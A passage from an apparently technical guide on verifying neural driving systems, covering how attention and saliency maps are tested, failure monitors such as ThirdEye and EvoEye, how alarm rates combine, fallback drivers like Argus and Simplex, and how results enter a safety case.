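where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and <sup>+</sup> sets negative values to zero. The method then multiplies the layers' matrices, as rollout does.

For the planner, the chosen output could be how far left the car will be after two seconds. A lorry in the oncoming lane, which pushes the path to the right, would then have a negative effect and would not appear on the map, so the team should draw a second map for movement to the right.

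*GMAR* (2025) falls between the two methods, keeping the structure of rollout but using gradients to weight each head. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reports that Chefer and colleagues later extended their method to attention between two sets of tokens. Driving networks need this extension wherever grid cells attend to images or a planner attends to objects. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still favours rollout for some tests because it stays closest to the weights by which the network routes information.

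*Saliency maps* are different from all of these, although papers often call them attention maps. A saliency map estimates how much each pixel influences the output, and engineers can compute one even for a network without attention. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) classes saliency maps as explanations made after the fact and attention as part of the model. Evidence about one kind of map does not automatically apply to the other, so the label matters to a team choosing a method.

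### The cyclist gets 4% of the attention

Suppose the planner gives the cyclist only 4% of its attention, but the path changes when the team deletes the cyclist from the object list. The value vectors can explain this. In a simplified planner with one attention layer, let one number in the output set how far the car moves to the left:

| Input | Attention weight | Value (m) | Contribution (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
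| Cyclist | 0.04 | 12.5 | 0.50 |
| Parked van | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Route | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |

The car moves 0.52 m to the left. Without the cyclist, the other weights rise slightly so that they still add up to one, and the car moves only 0.02 m. The cyclist therefore accounts for nearly all the movement despite having the smallest weight. In this simple case, multiplying each weight by its gradient gives exactly the contributions in the last column, which is why gradient-weighted maps can highlight an influential input even when its raw weight is small.

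A share of 4% may not be small, since the average share is 2% if the planner reads 50 tokens. The cyclist's position may also reach the planner indirectly, for instance if the route token encoded it at an earlier layer. The team can examine this by comparing two edits. Deleting the cyclist from the input blocks both direct and indirect information, while setting only the planner's attention to the cyclist to zero blocks just the direct information. If the first edit moves the planned path by 0.50 m and the second by 0.10 m, most of the information arrives through other tokens.

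If deleting an irrelevant object does not move the path as far, the team should conclude that the plan depends on the cyclist in this scene and that the map was a poor guide to that dependence. Conversely, if the cyclist has 60% of the attention but deleting the cyclist changes nothing, the cyclist's value vector may have little effect, or a second cyclist alongside may require the same path.

### Is attention an explanation?

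In 2019, language researchers disputed whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if it does, attention should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction. They mainly tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then apply one attention layer.

For the first requirement, they compared attention with gradients using Kendall's *τ*. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A *τ* of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs.

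| Task | Recurrent network | Network that processes each word separately |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST dataset) | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Topic of newsgroup posts | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Gradients are also an imperfect standard, but they agreed with the effect of deleting a word more closely than attention agreed with either measure, by more than 0.2 on average. The columns may differ because, in the recurrent network, the vector at the position of "waste" also contains information from the words around it, so a high weight there need not mean that this word mattered. The same mixing could explain why Abnar and Zuidema found raw attention useful in the first layer of a transformer and much less useful in the last.

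To test the second requirement, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". A computer search found very different weights that highlighted "was" and left the prediction at 0.01, where 0 means certainly negative. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

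Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), objected that this treats the weights as if they were independent of the network that computes them. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text, whereas a real network must produce all its weights with one set of parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second network to give the same predictions as the first with different attention. As *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) describes the experiment, training minimises the difference in predictions while maximising the difference in attention, which amounts to

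L = D<sub>predictions</sub> − λD<sub>attention</sub>

where *λ* sets the balance between the two aims. This is a harder test, and its outcome depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method produced different attention for text classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Even when it succeeds, the meaning is unclear. *Staying True to Your Word* points out that the second network may have found another valid reason for the same answer. A film review can contain several negative words, and a planner can have two good reasons to slow down.

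The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace's alternative weights are strong evidence against calling the highlighted word *the* reason for a prediction, but weaker evidence against using attention as a first indication of how a particular trained network works. Neither experiment used a driving transformer, but a team can easily repeat the shuffling test on its own planner. If shuffling the attention weights over the objects hardly changes the planned path, the attention map cannot explain that path.

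### High attention on empty background

The attention weights for a query must add up to one, so a head gives weight to some patches even when none is relevant. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that several large image networks gave high attention to a few patches of plain background. The tokens at these patches had unusually large values and held little information about their own part of the image. The networks seemed to use them to store information about the whole image. When Darcet and colleagues retrained the networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, to hold this information, the bright spots at the background patches disappeared from the attention maps.

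Language models have a similar feature, called an *attention sink*. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, showed that many heads put much of their attention weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever these are. Removing those tokens from the model's memory made its predictions far worse, but replacing them with line breaks almost restored the original quality, so the words themselves hardly mattered. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained models of up to a billion parameters without requiring attention weights to add up to one. No sinks appeared, which is good evidence that the requirement helps to cause them.

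In a driving network, the sink could be a patch of sky or the first segment of the route. In the earlier table, the route has 86% of the attention and a value of zero, which would fit this pattern. The team can look for sinks by averaging the maps over many scenes. If a token has high attention in all of them, that attention probably does not depend on the traffic. The team should then replace the token's content with content from another scene instead of deleting it, because deletion forces the heads to redistribute their weight, which can change the path by itself.

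Sinks may also distort rollout. *AtMan* (2023) reports that rollout maps for a model that generates text from images had large false highlights at the last two image patches, perhaps because each token in the model can attend only to earlier ones.

### Tests a map should pass

If an attention map shows what the planner relied on, it should predict the effect of deleting objects. For each scene, the team deletes the object with the highest weight and measures how far the path moves, with the same precautions as in the earlier tests on whole interface outputs. It then restores the object, deletes a random one and compares the two results over many scenes. Deleting the nearest object instead of a random one is a stricter comparison, since near objects usually matter more.

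Suppose deleting the highest-weighted object moves the path by 0.40 m on average, compared with 0.38 m for deleting the nearest object and 0.05 m for deleting a random one. The map is then much better than chance at identifying objects that affect the path, but only slightly better than ranking them by distance. The team should also delete objects in the reverse order, starting with the lowest weight. If the path moves early in that sequence, the map has given a low weight to an object that affects the path. Chefer and colleagues tested their image maps in both orders.

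*Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein, 2023) builds saliency maps from a detector's raw attention, which takes less computation than using gradients. It evaluates the maps by altering the detector's input on the nuScenes driving dataset.

The effects of deletions can also be used as the map. *AtMan* changes a model's attention to each token and measures the effect on the output. On a set of photographs, its maps had a mean average precision of 65.5 for locating the named object, compared with 43.6 for rollout. On questions about a text, the figures were 73.7 for AtMan and 23.1 for rollout. This comparison puts rollout at a disadvantage because Abnar and Zuidema designed it for a different kind of transformer. The scores also measure whether the map highlights what a person would consider correct, which may differ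 from what the model used.

Another way to test a map is to check whether it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew the maps again. Maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. Those from guided backpropagation, a method known for its sharp pictures, stayed almost the same even with random weights in the later layers. Such a map mostly traces edges in the image, so it would look convincing even for a network that had learned nothing. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly assigned labels and checked whether the maps differed from those of a properly trained network.

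For the planner, the team can randomise the last layer, then the last two, and so on, each time calculating the rank correlation between the map's old and new weights over the objects. If the correlation stays near one, the map does not depend on what those layers learned. Raw attention from an early layer will always fail this test when only later layers change, because it is computed before them. Biccari and colleagues found different rollout profiles in trained and untrained networks, but a map that changes with the network's parameters can still highlight the wrong object.

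| Test | Result that supports the map | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the highest-weighted object | The path moves more than after deleting a random or the nearest object | No difference |
| Delete the lowest-weighted objects first | The path hardly moves at first | The path moves early |
| Shuffle the planner's attention weights | The path changes | The path stays the same |
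| Randomise the trained layers | The map changes | The map stays the same |
| Average the maps over many scenes | Weights vary with the traffic | The same token is always highest |

### PlanT: ranking vehicles by attention

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that is well suited to these methods. Its input is a list of vehicles and route segments, each with its own token, so an attention map assigns one number to each vehicle instead of one to each of thousands of pixels. An additional learned token collects the information for the path. Renz and colleagues rank the vehicles by summing this token's attention to each one over all layers and heads.

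To test the ranking, they used a rule-based driver in the CARLA simulator that normally checks for collisions with every vehicle. They let it see only the vehicle that ranked highest and compared its driving score with its usual one:

RFDS = 100 × (score when seeing one vehicle)/(score when seeing all vehicles)

| How the vehicle was chosen | RFDS |
|---|---|
| Nearest to the car | 29.13 |
| Largest effect when removed from the input of PlanCNN, a planner without attention | 82.83 |
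| Most attention in PlanT | 96.82 |

In most cases, the vehicle that received the most attention was thus the one the driver needed to avoid. In one scene, PlanT gave the most attention to a distant vehicle rather than to two nearer ones that were moving away quickly. In another, it gave the most attention to a vehicle close behind the car instead of the relevant one.

The score measures whether the highlighted vehicle matters for safe driving, but not whether PlanT's own path depended on it, because a different driver used the ranking. The comparison with PlanCNN has the same limitation. Removing vehicles may have correctly identified the ones PlanCNN relied on, and those may have been the wrong ones. Deleting the top-ranked vehicle from PlanT's own input would have tested the map more directly.

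In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) tested a later version of the planner with such edits. It scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, close to the 97.0 of the rule-based driver it learned from. Yet when they moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite one, the planner still steered around it as if it were in the way. When they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, the planner did not react. It had learned to respond to cones, since every construction site in its training data had them.

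An attention map with bright cones would probably have looked sensible to an engineer, because cones do mark construction sites. A second fault would not have appeared on a map of objects, because it involved the car's own angle. Object positions are relative to the car, so this angle is part of every token and belongs to no single object. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car in scenes where oncoming traffic blocked overtaking, and at about 10 to 15° the planned speed rose abruptly to that of normal driving. In the training data, the car had pulled out only when the road was clear, so the planner had learned to associate this angle with being able to go. Finding these faults required deliberate changes to the input.

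### ThirdEye: turning maps into failure warnings

A map may be useful as a warning even if it doesn't explain anything. An early example is *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), in which a second network learned to predict PilotNet's steering error. It did better with saliency maps than with the camera images.

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built a monitor that needs no examples of failures. They call its input attention maps, but the car's network, DAVE-2, has no attention. The maps are saliency maps from a method called SmoothGrad. For an image *x* and steering output *f*, it averages the gradients over *n* noisy copies of the image:

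h(x) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> ∂f(x + noise<sub>i</sub>)/∂x

ThirdEye reduces each map to one number in one of three ways: its average brightness, the average change since the previous map, or the error when an autoencoder trained on normal maps reproduces it. The alarm threshold is the level that 95% of scores stay below in normal driving. The table gives results for the second method, using the highest score in each one-second window and averaging over warning times of one to three seconds.

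| Cause of the 349 failures | Precision | Recall | F<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and light | 30% | 100% | 80% |
| Moderate weather | 34% | 96% | 80% |
| Faults introduced in training | 69% | 100% | 96% |
| Average | 44% | 99% | 85% |

ThirdEye found almost every failure, but more than half of its alarms were false. SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor described earlier, had an average *F*<sub>3</sub> of 57% on the same failures.

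These results show little about where the network was sensitive. As Stocco and colleagues define it, the second score averages the differences between corresponding pixels, which equals the change in the map's average brightness. If the bright area moved from the lane markings to the trees without becoming brighter or darker, the score would be zero. The autoencoder score takes position into account, yet its average *F*<sub>3</sub> was also 85%. Much of the warning may come from the overall strength of the gradients.

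ThirdEye did worse in a later comparison by Grewal and colleagues, part of their study of ensembles. They defined the time windows by each recording's actual frame rate and used the best threshold for each monitor. ThirdEye's precision fell to 24%, its recall to 88% and its *F*<sub>3</sub> to 66%, behind both SelfOracle and the ensembles. It also took about 105 times as long per image as the ensembles, because it has to compute gradients for many noisy copies of the image. On this evidence, a team that needs a monitor for a moving car has little reason to choose ThirdEye.

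### Do maps help people find faults?

The evidence on human readers is limited and not encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) showed people the predictions of image classifiers, some deliberately defective, with saliency maps and asked whether they would recommend each model. Participants mostly failed to identify the defective models from the maps and relied on whether the predictions looked right. The paper also found that several map methods did reveal one kind of fault, where a classifier had learned to recognise the background instead of the object. The study did not use transformer attention or driving scenes, so it is only indirect evidence about a planner's map.

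Published examples can't fill this gap, because researchers choose which ones to show. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) is unusual in presenting both driving scenes where sparse attention maps highlight a plausible cause for the car's behaviour and scenes where they miss the correct one. It raises the possibility that, in the scenes where the maps fail, the attention model can't explain the situation correctly. An engineer who finds a cyclist missing from such a map during an investigation may likewise not know whether the fault is in the planner or in the map.

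A team can measure how much attention maps help its own engineers diagnose failures. It could prepare 40 recorded failures with known causes, such as a misplaced cyclist or a reliance on cones, and give each engineer maps for a random half of them. It would then compare the share of causes the engineers identify correctly, and the time they take, with and without maps. Some of the maps should come from a planner with randomised weights. If these help as much as the real ones, the engineers are probably benefiting from the extra time spent looking at the scene. The team should also record how confident the engineers are in their wrong answers, because a convincing map could make them stop looking too early.

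## Combining the checks into a verdict

Each of the four checks misses some kinds of failure, so a team has to choose which checks to combine, work out how often their alarms will be right, and decide what the system should do after an alarm.

### Which check catches which failure

Four cases from the running example show where the gaps are. In the first, the car is on a type of road absent from the training data, and the perception network leaves the cyclist off the object list. In the second, the cyclist's reported distance jumps from 20.0 to 26.0 m within 0.2 s. In the third, the network reports the cyclist as a motorcyclist in every frame, with 97% confidence. In the fourth, the object list is correct but the planner does not use it.

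| Failure | Ground truth | Ensemble spread | Plausibility check | Attention map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cyclist on an unfamiliar road | Catches it if the test includes such roads | Catches it if some of the networks detect the cyclist | Misses it unless an earlier list or another sensor includes the cyclist | Misses it |
| Position jump | Catches it | Catches it if the networks jump by different amounts | Catches it | Misses it |
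| Confident, plausible wrong class | Catches it if the label is right | Misses it if the networks agree | Misses it | Misses it |
| Correct list that the planner ignores | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it at this interface | May hint at it |

Comparison with ground truth detects the first three failures, but only in recorded or simulated tests that contain them. During operation, the wrong class is the hardest to detect, because a motorcycle could be that size and move at that speed, and five networks trained on the same labels may all make the same mistake. The prediction network may then predict that the cyclist will accelerate like a motorcycle.

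Only the editing tests described earlier can confirm the fourth failure, but a low attention weight on the cyclist is a reason to run them. In a moving car, the team can add a plausibility rule at the next interface, such as an alarm when the planned path passes within 1.0 m of a listed object. This rule can't show why the path is too close, but it catches the cases where ignoring the list is dangerous.

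### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1% of frames contain a failure, and a check has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 frames, it flags 80 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 sound frames. Only 80 of its 575 alarms, about 14%, are real. For a failure rate *π*, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the share of real alarms is

πd/(πd + (1 − π)f)

If the team adds a second check of the same quality, it can raise an alarm either only when both checks flag a problem or whenever at least one does. If the checks are independent, both flag a failure with probability 0.8² = 64%, and at least one does with probability 1 − 0.2² = 96%. The table also shows the probabilities when the checks' results have a correlation of 0.5.

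| Alarm rule | Failures flagged (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Both checks, independent | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Either check, independent | 96 | 965 | 9% |
| Both checks, correlation 0.5 | 72 | 260 | 22% |
| Either check, correlation 0.5 | 88 | 730 | 11% |

At ten frames a second, a single check would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. Two independent checks that must agree would raise one about every 40 seconds, but they would miss more than a third of the failures. Requiring agreement makes sense before hard braking, while an alarm from either check may be enough for the car to slow down slightly.

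Correlation between the checks removes much of the benefit of both rules. When both checks must flag a frame, the share of alarms that are real falls from 72% to 22%, because the two checks tend to raise false alarms on the same frames. When either check is enough, the share of failures that neither flags triples from 4% to 12%. Such correlation can easily arise in practice. In fog, for example, all five networks in an ensemble may classify the road as empty, while the camera used to check the lidar also fails to detect the cyclist.

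To measure the correlation, the team runs both checks on the same labelled cases. If *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the shares that each check flags and *p*<sub>AB</sub> is the share that both flag, the correlation is

ρ = (p<sub>AB</sub> − p<sub>A</sub>p<sub>B</sub>)/√(p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>))

If each check flags 80 of 100 failures, with 72 in common, *ρ* is (0.72 − 0.64)/0.16 = 0.5. The team should calculate *ρ* separately for failures and sound cases. In the example above, pooling all 10,000 frames would give a correlation of 0.10 even for the independent checks, because both flag failures more often than sound frames.

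Estimating the correlation between two checks requires a fair number of failures from separate encounters. With 25 failures, the measured correlation between two independent checks would have a standard error of about 0.2. The team should also measure the combined rule's detection and false alarm rates directly, since it will use those rates. The correlation mainly helps the team choose a better second check.

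### The audit of latent-space monitors

A team can also train a monitor, usually a small network that learns from labelled failures to predict new ones. It can use the driving network's latent features or only that network's outputs. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether the latent features help enough to justify the extra effort. The paper used two existing networks, the lane-mapping network LaneSegNet, which takes images from seven cameras, and the VAD planner, without changing either.

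Their protocol has three steps. The first measures how unusual a network's features are compared with those from its training data, and tests whether unusual features go with larger errors. The second trains a small network to predict failures from the features. The third trains a monitor on readable information alone, then adds the latent features to its input and measures the improvement on the same cases. They fitted every monitor and set every threshold on training data, keeping related frames together, and used the validation data only for the final scores.

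For LaneSegNet, a frame counted as a failure if the Chamfer distance between predicted and true lanes averaged more than 0.5 m. The readable input was 167 numbers calculated from the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, curvature and consistency of width. For VAD, a planned path counted as a failure if it averaged more than 2 m from the human driver's path over three seconds. Its readable input was 24 numbers describing the car's state, the driving command and the planned path.

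| Monitor's input | AUROC for LaneSegNet | AUROC for VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Latent features | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Readable information | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 |

The latent features predicted failure well, but the readable information predicted it better, and combining the two brought no statistically significant gain. For LaneSegNet, adding the latent features changed the AUROC by −0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.035 to 0.008. Over five training runs, the average change was +0.006, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.027, so a small benefit is still possible. Advani and colleagues also trained two separate monitors and combined their scores instead of their inputs. With the riskiest 20% of frames rejected, combining the scores reduced the failure rate among the remaining frames only from 32.86% to 32.78%.

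Comparing the latent features with only some of the readable information would have led to the opposite conclusion. In a test that also counted planned collisions as failures, VAD's latent features reached 0.844, compared with 0.753 for the car's state and command alone and 0.815 for the planned path and command. The monitor overtook the latent features only when it had all of the readable information, reaching 0.900.

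The VAD result is partly circular because the planned path helps to define the failure. Advani and colleagues therefore tested two more types of failure, which depend on surroundings that the readable input does not include. For paths that would touch the edge of the road, the latent features scored 0.780, the readable information scored 0.818, and the two combined scored 0.802. For paths within 1 m of another road user, the latent features and the readable information scored almost the same, at 0.705 and 0.703. Circularity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

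They also found that a high AUROC can reflect something trivial, such as whether the car is turning. When failure was defined as a planned direction more than 10° off, the driving command alone gave an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On strongly curved paths, all the monitors performed close to chance.

The audit covers two networks and fairly simple monitors, so a more elaborate monitor might extract more from the features. The LaneSegNet test leaves out missing and extra lanes, and the VAD tests are open-loop. The car's state may also be unusually informative on nuScenes, where planners without cameras scored well.

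A lane map is an internal interface if a planner reads it, so the LaneSegNet experiment compares two places to look inside a larger system, and the readable one was more useful. The result therefore doesn't support examining only a system's final output. A team that already has an object list or a lane map should build a monitor on that first, then keep latent features only if they improve the monitor on separate data.

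### Monitors that use internal signals

Advani and colleagues describe two methods that make a stronger case for internal signals. RiskMonitor uses the internal planning and motion features of VAD and UniAD to predict collision-loss events, in which a planned path incurs a penalty for colliding. REDOUBT, a safety check for motion planning, combines a test for unfamiliar latent features with the uncertainty of the output. The audit is consistent with this work in that latent features can predict failure, but it also raises the question of whether they improve a monitor that already has the car's state and planned path.

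In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) use a different kind of internal signal, the readable messages between the modules of Baidu's Apollo driving system. Their monitor reads the detected objects, predicted paths, planned path and control commands from the last five frames, which span a quarter of a second. A small network with about 25,000 parameters then estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds. They tested the monitor in the CARLA simulator with vehicles cutting in on a highway and at a junction where the Apollo car has no right of way.

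| Measure | Highway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Frames within three seconds of a collision | 3.8% | 15.3% |
| Share of these frames flagged | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Share of alarms that were real | 21.7% | 71.1% |
| AUROC | 0.774 | 0.918 |
| AUROC with only the detected objects | 0.719 | 0.905 |
| AUROC of an autoencoder using the same messages | 0.579 | 0.714 |

Few of the highway alarms were real, partly because dangerous frames are rare there. Reading all four kinds of message worked better than reading only the object list, but the object list provided most of the benefit. Adding predicted paths alone slightly lowered the AUROC at the junction, so adding interfaces does not always improve a monitor.

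The monitor's results look better when counted by whole drive than by frame. It raised an alarm before all 25 highway collisions and 98 of 99 junction collisions, with median warning times of 4.2 and 2.8 s. However, only 37% of the highway drives with an alarm ended in a collision. The median highway warning came before the three-second window began, so many first warnings counted as false alarms in the frame-by-frame results. A team should report both counts, because in the whole-drive count a single early false alarm can make a monitor seem to have predicted a collision.

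### What the car can do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the car can respond safely. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that temporarily replaces a neural planner with a rule-based driver. For each planned path, the system predicts how the car and everything around it will move over three seconds, and checks for collisions, ignored stop signals and unnecessary standstills.

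The rule-based driver takes over when four of the last five checks detect a predicted collision or ignored signal. It looks for a route around obstacles and adjusts its speed to the nearest hazard. Meanwhile, the monitor keeps checking the neural planner's paths, and the planner regains control after 20 checks in a row without a hazard.

On average across three end-to-end systems, Argus took over before 94% of violations, but 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. With Argus, UniAD's driving score on Bench2Drive still rose from 44.6 to 68.6, and its collisions fell from 10.7 to 4.9 per kilometre. A false alarm disrupts driving less than it would if every alarm caused an emergency stop, because the substitute driver usually keeps the car moving.

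Wang, Lu and colleagues also varied the number of checks needed for a takeover, using UniAD on ten routes:

| Takeover rule | Takeovers that were necessary | Violations preceded by a takeover | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive check | 30% | 100% | 78.5 |
| Four of the last five | 67% | 100% | 83.6 |
| Eight of the last ten | 60% | 50% | 64.6 |

Waiting for more evidence helped at first, but the last rule often reacted too late. Ten routes are too few to find the best setting for another car, though they show that a team should test the whole response, not just the alarm.

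In a *Simplex* design, a complex component drives the car and a simpler one, which engineers can verify, overrides it when necessary. An earlier version for perception used a conventional lidar program to look for obstacles that the neural network had missed, and stopped the car if the program found one. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) added two ways to avoid needless stops.

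First, the simple layer sends the missed obstacle to the planner to get a new path. The car follows this path if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. In simulation, this let the car finish 29 of 39 routes with an undetected obstacle in its lane. Second, the simple layer uses the neural network's lane lines to select a response. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores those farther away. With an undetected obstacle close to the car's lane, this raised the share of completed routes from 10% to 70%, without a collision in any of the ten runs.

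The guarantee depends on strong assumptions, including working sensors and stationary obstacles. It also holds for obstacles moving away, such as the cyclist in the example, because their motion gives the car more room to stop. It does not cover a cyclist crossing the road.

Bansal and colleagues also prove when the simple layer may use a neural output without losing its protection against a faulty obstacle detector. It may use lane detection, which neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it, but not an earlier processing step that feeds the detector, since one fault could then disable both the detector and the check on it. A team can apply this test to any monitor by tracing where its inputs come from. But two elements with no data path between them can still fail together, for instance when rain affects sensors they share, so the team also has to measure how correlated their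 failures are.

### Thresholds, release tests and monitoring in operation

The false alarm rate can shift in the final test even when a team sets its alarm thresholds on separate encounters. Cheng and colleagues chose thresholds on validation data for target false alarm rates of 5% and 1%, then left them unchanged. Their published results imply actual rates of about 7% and 1.9% on the highway test. The highway validation data came from only 25 drives, which may explain part of the difference. If data are scarce, a team can use the method from the latent-monitor audit, which splits the training encounters into five groups and scores each group with a monitor trained on the other four. The team then uses these scores to set the threshold.

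Before release, the team can test the element using labels, edits to the interface and hours of work on each case. These tests support a claim about how often the element fails in stated conditions. A monitor in the car supports a separate claim about the share of remaining failures it flags. If the perception network fails in at most 1% of encounters and the monitor flags 80% of its failures, at most 0.2% of encounters contain an unflagged failure. This assumes the monitor works as well on the failures that remain after release as on those in the test, which may be optimistic because the team will have repaired many of the failures it knew about.

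The response also has to fit within the time available. In the cyclist example, the 1.67 m error budget allows at most 0.167 s of extra delay at 10 m/s, even if the reported position is exact. The monitor of Cheng and colleagues takes only 2.5 ms per calculation. The Argus monitor takes about 365 ms because it builds its own view of the surroundings from the cameras. It runs in parallel with the planner, so it doesn't slow planning, but at 10 m/s the car travels 3.65 m before the result is ready. Waiting for four positive results at ten frames a second adds at least 0.3 s after the first.

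### What to repeat after retraining

In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) say that after a change to a car already in use, developers should assess the change's likely effects, repeat earlier tests to find anything that has got worse (regression testing), verify the system again and update the safety documents. For interface checks, the amount of work depends on what has changed.

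| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Perception network | Ground-truth tests, readouts, spread tests, alarm thresholds and tests of whether the planner uses the list |
| Planner only | Tests of whether it uses the list, path checks and closed-loop tests |
| Monitor only | Thresholds, detection and false alarm rates, and correlation with other checks |
| Any part of a system that the team then trains jointly | All of the above |

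If only the planner has changed, the object-list results on recorded data remain valid. In a closed-loop test, however, the new planner may take the car to places where the cameras have a different view, and perception may then do worse.

Retraining a monitor can also improve one of its rates while worsening another. Cheng and colleagues retrained their monitor on simulated drives chosen based on its earlier mistakes. At the junction, the share of dangerous frames it flagged rose from 64.8% to 75.0%, but the share of its alarms that were real fell from 71.1% to 68.5%. On the highway, both shares rose.

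The team should compare the old and new versions case by case. If each fails in three of 300 encounters, their failure rates are the same, but the new version may have missed three cyclists that the old one detected.

### How results enter a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim in a safety case as a statement that is either true or false, and evidence as something that establishes relevant facts, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

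Chen and colleagues use the Assurance 2.0 method, which also requires explicit counterarguments, called *defeaters*. Developers must answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Chen and colleagues apply the method to the self-driving system of the British company Wayve, which uses a single neural network for the whole driving task. A complete case would have at least 150 parts. Much of the evidence in their examples, such as requirements documents and testers' résumés, concerns the development process. Interface results would add direct evidence of what the network does.

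In the cyclist example, the claim could be that the perception network reports cyclists in time in at least 99% of daylight encounters at speeds up to 10 m/s. The evidence is a test of 300 encounters without a failure, scored against the kind of pass and fail criteria that ISO/PAS 8800 requires.

| Counterargument | Possible answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The labels may omit cyclists | Other people checked a random sample of images | Cyclists that nobody noticed |
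| The planner may ignore the object list | Moving the cyclist in the list changed the path | Scenes unlike those in the test |
| The monitor may fail together with the network | The team measured its detection rate on known failures | Kinds of failure not yet seen |
| The network may have changed since the test | The version numbers match | Any later update |

The last counterargument is harder to answer when another company supplies the model. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update a model outside the system owner's control, so the owner can't assume the version in use is still the one it tested. A contract that fixes the version, or an automatic check that blocks untested versions, would address this.

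### A template for one interface

A report on an interface should let a reader reconstruct the verdict without access to the team's code. The following example uses invented figures.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Interface and versions | Object list from perception 4.2 to prediction 3.1 |
| Conditions | Daylight, dry road, no more than 10 m/s |
| Accuracy | No failures in 300 independent encounters, so a failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence |
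| Use by the next element | Moving the cyclist by 1.0 m changed the forecast in 58 of 60 scenes; moving a parked car behind the vehicle changed it in 1 |
| Alarm rule | High ensemble spread or a broken plausibility rule; thresholds set on 200 other encounters |
| Alarm results | 44 of 50 failures flagged (88%); false alarms in 22 of 300 sound encounters (7%) |
| Correlation | Both checks missed 6 of the 50 failures; independent checks would have missed about 2 |
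| Expected share of real alarms | About 11% if 1% of encounters fail |
| Response and delay | Car slows down; alarm ready 0.05 s after the object list |
| Open counterarguments | Test contained no cargo bikes; alarm delay not yet included in the error budget |
| Verdict | Accuracy criterion met in the stated conditions; no claim for night or cargo bikes; monitor not approved until the team recalculates the error budget |

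The report should also state where the 50 failures came from. The network did not fail in any of the 300 ordinary encounters, so the team had to collect failures elsewhere, for example at night or from an older version of the network. The monitor's 88% detection rate was measured on those failures and may be lower for a rare failure on an ordinary day.
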